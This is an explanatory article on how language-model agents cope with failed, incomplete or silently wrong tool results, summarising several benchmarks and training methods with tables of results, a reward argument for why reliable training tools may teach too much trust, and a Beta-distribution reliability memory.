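Checks in a harness catch only the faults someone planned for, and the model has to handle the rest. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing models do this by introducing five kinds of fault into tool results: failed calls, incomplete replies, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant text. On tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.73 to 0.57, both with reasoning turned on. Vague or contradictory user requests lowered the scores less, to 0.72 and 0.65.

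These scores mix explicit failures with silent errors. The disturbances are probably harsher than ordinary faults, because the researchers tuned the prompt that generated them to make a strong reference model fail while keeping each task solvable.

### Why reliable tools may teach too much trust

One possible cause is that models learn to use tools in environments where the tools always work. In reinforcement learning, a model tends to repeat whatever raises its reward. Let $w$ be the share of tool results that are wrong, $g$ the average reward gained by checking a wrong one, and $k$ the reward lost by spending an extra step on any check. On average, a check changes the reward by

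$$w\,g - k$$

If no result is ever wrong in training, $w$ is zero and every check lowers the reward. With invented values of $g = 0.5$ and $k = 0.02$, checking raises the reward on average only if more than 4% of results are wrong. A model that learns by imitating successful runs has a similar problem, because those runs contain no examples of an agent doubting a tool for good reason.

This explanation is still a hypothesis for silent errors. When Yang and colleagues trained models only on correct search results, some models became more likely to adopt wrong results and others became less likely to.

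The evidence on explicit failures is more direct. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of one small model, Qwen2.5 3B. The test harness replaced the result of the first tool call with an error message, and the model passed if its next call was correct. The last column of the table is the accuracy with working tools minus the published drop.

| Further training | Accuracy, tools work | Accuracy, first call fails |
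|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Training the model to imitate clean examples almost eliminated its ability to recover from errors. Reinforcement learning on clean examples also lowered accuracy after an error, by about 5 points in this model and by 4 and 1 points in two other small models, though differences this small could be due to chance.

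### Randomised training environments

The last row of the table shows Zhou and colleagues' proposed remedy. Robotics researchers often train robots in simulations with randomly varied friction, lighting and weights, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to text by training the model on requests with typos, lists with duplicate tool names, and misleading tool descriptions.

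None of the training examples included a failed tool call, yet the model handled failures better than it did after training on clean examples. When the first call failed, its accuracy fell by 23.1 points instead of 31.5, a drop about 27% smaller.

The improvement seems to come from persistence. Out of 1,194 tests with an error, the model made no further tool call in about 240, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428. The scoring favours persistence, because the model got full credit for calling the right tool again even after a refused login, which a retry would seldom fix in practice. All six runtime faults in the test were explicit, including timeouts, rate limits and unreadable replies. A silent error produces no message to prompt a retry, so these results don't show whether the training would help with one.

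### Imitating recoveries

A more obvious approach is to show the model what recovery looks like. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, started from recorded agent runs and cut each one off at its first failure. GPT-5 then wrote a continuation in which the agent retried, corrected its request, switched tools or stopped with an explanation. The resulting dataset has more than 50,000 runs, about 80% of them with failures. During training, the model minimises

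$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

where the first term measures how badly it imitates the runs and the second counts the recovery steps again, with weight $\lambda$.

PALADIN's second part works after training. When a tool returns an error, software looks up the most similar of about 55 example failures and gives the agent the matching remedy. Together, the two parts raised Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86% (89.68% in the paper's results table). The next table separates their effects.

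| Model | No further training | Trained on successful runs | Trained on recoveries | Recoveries plus look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training on recoveries worked far better than training on successful runs for three of the four models, which supports the idea that models need examples of failure in their training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the choice between them made no difference, and all the extra benefit came from the look-up.

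These rates are probably too high. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the answers against a list of expected strategies, so a model trained to recover in GPT-5's style had an advantage.

Most of the faults in training and testing were explicit, such as timeouts, refused logins and server errors. Some replies were incomplete or malformed, but Vuddanti and colleagues don't report results for them separately. The look-up also needs an error to match, so half a sales table returned without a warning wouldn't trigger it.

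### Practising on the model's own mistakes

A fixed set of recorded failures can become outdated during training, because the model starts to make different mistakes as it improves. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore creates practice cases from the mistakes the model is currently making.

They build on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times. Each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and the method compares it with the group:

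$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, with a tiny constant added in practice to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all eight attempts fail and get the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Fission-GRPO turns a failed attempt into a new training exercise. It keeps the faulty call in the history and adds an error message, for example that the parameter `status` expects the value `OPEN`. The model then makes several new attempts from that point. When the fault is in the content of the call, a second language model writes the message after comparing the faulty call with the correct one.

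This training raised Qwen3 8B's overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75% on a test of multi-turn tool use from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and its recovery rate by 5.7 points. Before the training, the model recovered from about 20% of its errors, compared with more than half for Claude Sonnet 4.

The faults here were the model's own bad calls, and in training each one produced an error message. Many live APIs would have ignored the bad parameter and returned a believable number instead. The training teaches a model to use error messages well but not to cope without them, and the researchers don't report a test with silent errors.

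### Training with silent errors

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained and tested on both kinds of fault. In their simulated environments, 26% of ordinary tool calls return an explicit failure and 14% a silent error, up to a limit of five faults per run. There are three silent errors:

- a partial result, in which important fields are empty;
- a stale result, such as a delivered order that still appears as pending;
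- a factual error, in which a value is 10% to 25% too high or too low.

The environment also controls which response is good. In some runs the agent can still complete the task with the original tools, in others one tool is blocked and the agent must use a substitute, and in the rest the task cannot be completed. Without this control, an agent might look skilled just because a fault cleared when it retried.

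The main model was Qwen3 4B, which trained on 937 retail tasks. Chen and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a reliability memory, a block of text in the prompt with advice on how to respond to faults. They then tested the model on 402 other retail tasks:

| Version | Tools work | Tools have faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% |
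| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The gain did not depend entirely on the very high fault rate, since both measures together still raised the success rate from 53.2% to 62.2% when only 5% of calls had faults. Training alone had a weaker effect on other tasks, at 2.7 points for airline bookings and 1.5 for a general test of tool use.

The results also vary by type of fault. The next table covers three of the six explicit failures and all three silent errors.

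| Fault | Original model | With memory | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Refused login | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| Partial result | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Stale result | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Factual error | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The gains extended to runs with silent errors but were much smaller, at 6 to 13 points compared with 23 to 29 for explicit failures. With factual errors, the memory alone lowered success by 4.6 points, and training then added 10.5.

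Even these gains may overstate how well the model learned to handle silent errors. A run can contain up to five faults, so many runs with a stale value probably also had a timeout or a server error. Handling those better would also raise the success rate. The partial results were also fairly easy to spot, since an empty field is more noticeable than a missing row. Each model was trained only once, so training it again might give different figures.

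The training gave no reward for correctly giving up when a task had become impossible, so it can't show that a model learned when to abstain.

### A memory of past recoveries

The reliability memory has a fixed part and a part based on experience. The fixed part lists substitute tools and gives rules, such as retrying a failed tool at least once. The experience-based part estimates, for each tool and type of error, how often a run still succeeds after that error. The prompt advises a retry if recovery is likely, or a switch if recovery is unlikely and a substitute has a good record.

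Each estimate is a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability $p$:

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

After each run with the error, the software adds 1 to $\alpha$ if the run succeeded and 1 to $\beta$ if it failed. Suppose a new tool sometimes times out and nobody knows how often runs recover. A uniform prior, $\text{Beta}(1, 1)$, treats every value of $p$ as equally likely. If 8 of the next 10 runs with a timeout recover, the distribution becomes $\text{Beta}(9, 3)$, with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. This is a little below the observed 80% because, after only ten runs, the prior still pulls the estimate noticeably towards one half. After 80 recoveries in 100 runs, the mean would be 0.79.

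In the experiments, the counts mattered less than the fixed advice. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes those used in training, the original model succeeded in 23.2% of runs with faults. Adding only the estimates from earlier runs raised this to 24.9%, while adding the fixed advice with uninformative estimates raised it to 33.7%. With both the advice and the estimates from earlier runs, the rate was 37.8%, or 41.6% if the software also updated the counts after each test run.

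### Why the counts need a signal of success

To update the right count, the software needs a record of which error occurred and whether the run succeeded. A benchmark supplies both, since it creates the fault and includes the right answer. In a deployed system, a timeout is easy to record, but a silent error and the wrong answer it causes may both go unnoticed.

Suppose a tool returns a stale value in ten runs. The agent finds the right answer in two of them and gives a wrong one in the other eight, but no user complains. Updating a uniform prior correctly gives $\text{Beta}(3, 9)$, with a mean of 0.25. If the software counts every run without a complaint as a success, it gets $\text{Beta}(11, 1)$, with a mean of 0.92, and stale values from this tool appear almost harmless.

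This example is optimistic because it assumes the software detects that the ten values were stale. Usually it wouldn't, so it would leave the stale-value count unchanged. The agent has the same problem when it uses the memory, because it can't look up advice for stale values unless it suspects it has one. More reliable ways to judge success include reading the stored state after an action and having a person check a sample of answers.

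### When the reliable tool changes

Even accurate counts of a tool's successes and failures can mislead an agent after the tool's reliability changes. If a tool has worked in all 98 calls, a uniform prior gives an estimated reliability of 0.99. After ten failures in a row, the estimate is still 0.90. Counting only the latest ten calls would lower it to 0.08, but an estimate based on so few calls can also drop sharply after a few chance failures.

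*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studies how agents adapt to such a change without a memory of counts. The test resembles the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test from psychology, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. An agent has three groups of scheduling tools that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and which one works can change up to three times in 90 turns.

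Nobody announces the change, but a call to a tool outside the working group returns an explicit failure. The first two columns of figures in the table cover turns after a switch to a group that had never worked before. The other two give a score for the whole session, which is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.25.

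| Model | Turns completed | Calls to working group | Score | Score with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66% | 40% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Despite its low score, GPT-5.5 completed most turns because it called the working tool group alongside the others. The other models more often left the working group out. Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. This greatly helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but hardly changed the other two. GPT-5.5 had already completed most turns, so part of its gain must come from dropping redundant calls.

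The instruction works because a failed call is easy to recognise. If the broken tools had returned plausible wrong values, every call would have looked successful, and an agent following the same instruction would have kept using whichever tool it had called last. GPT-5.5's tendency to call several groups would then have been more useful, because it could have compared their answers.
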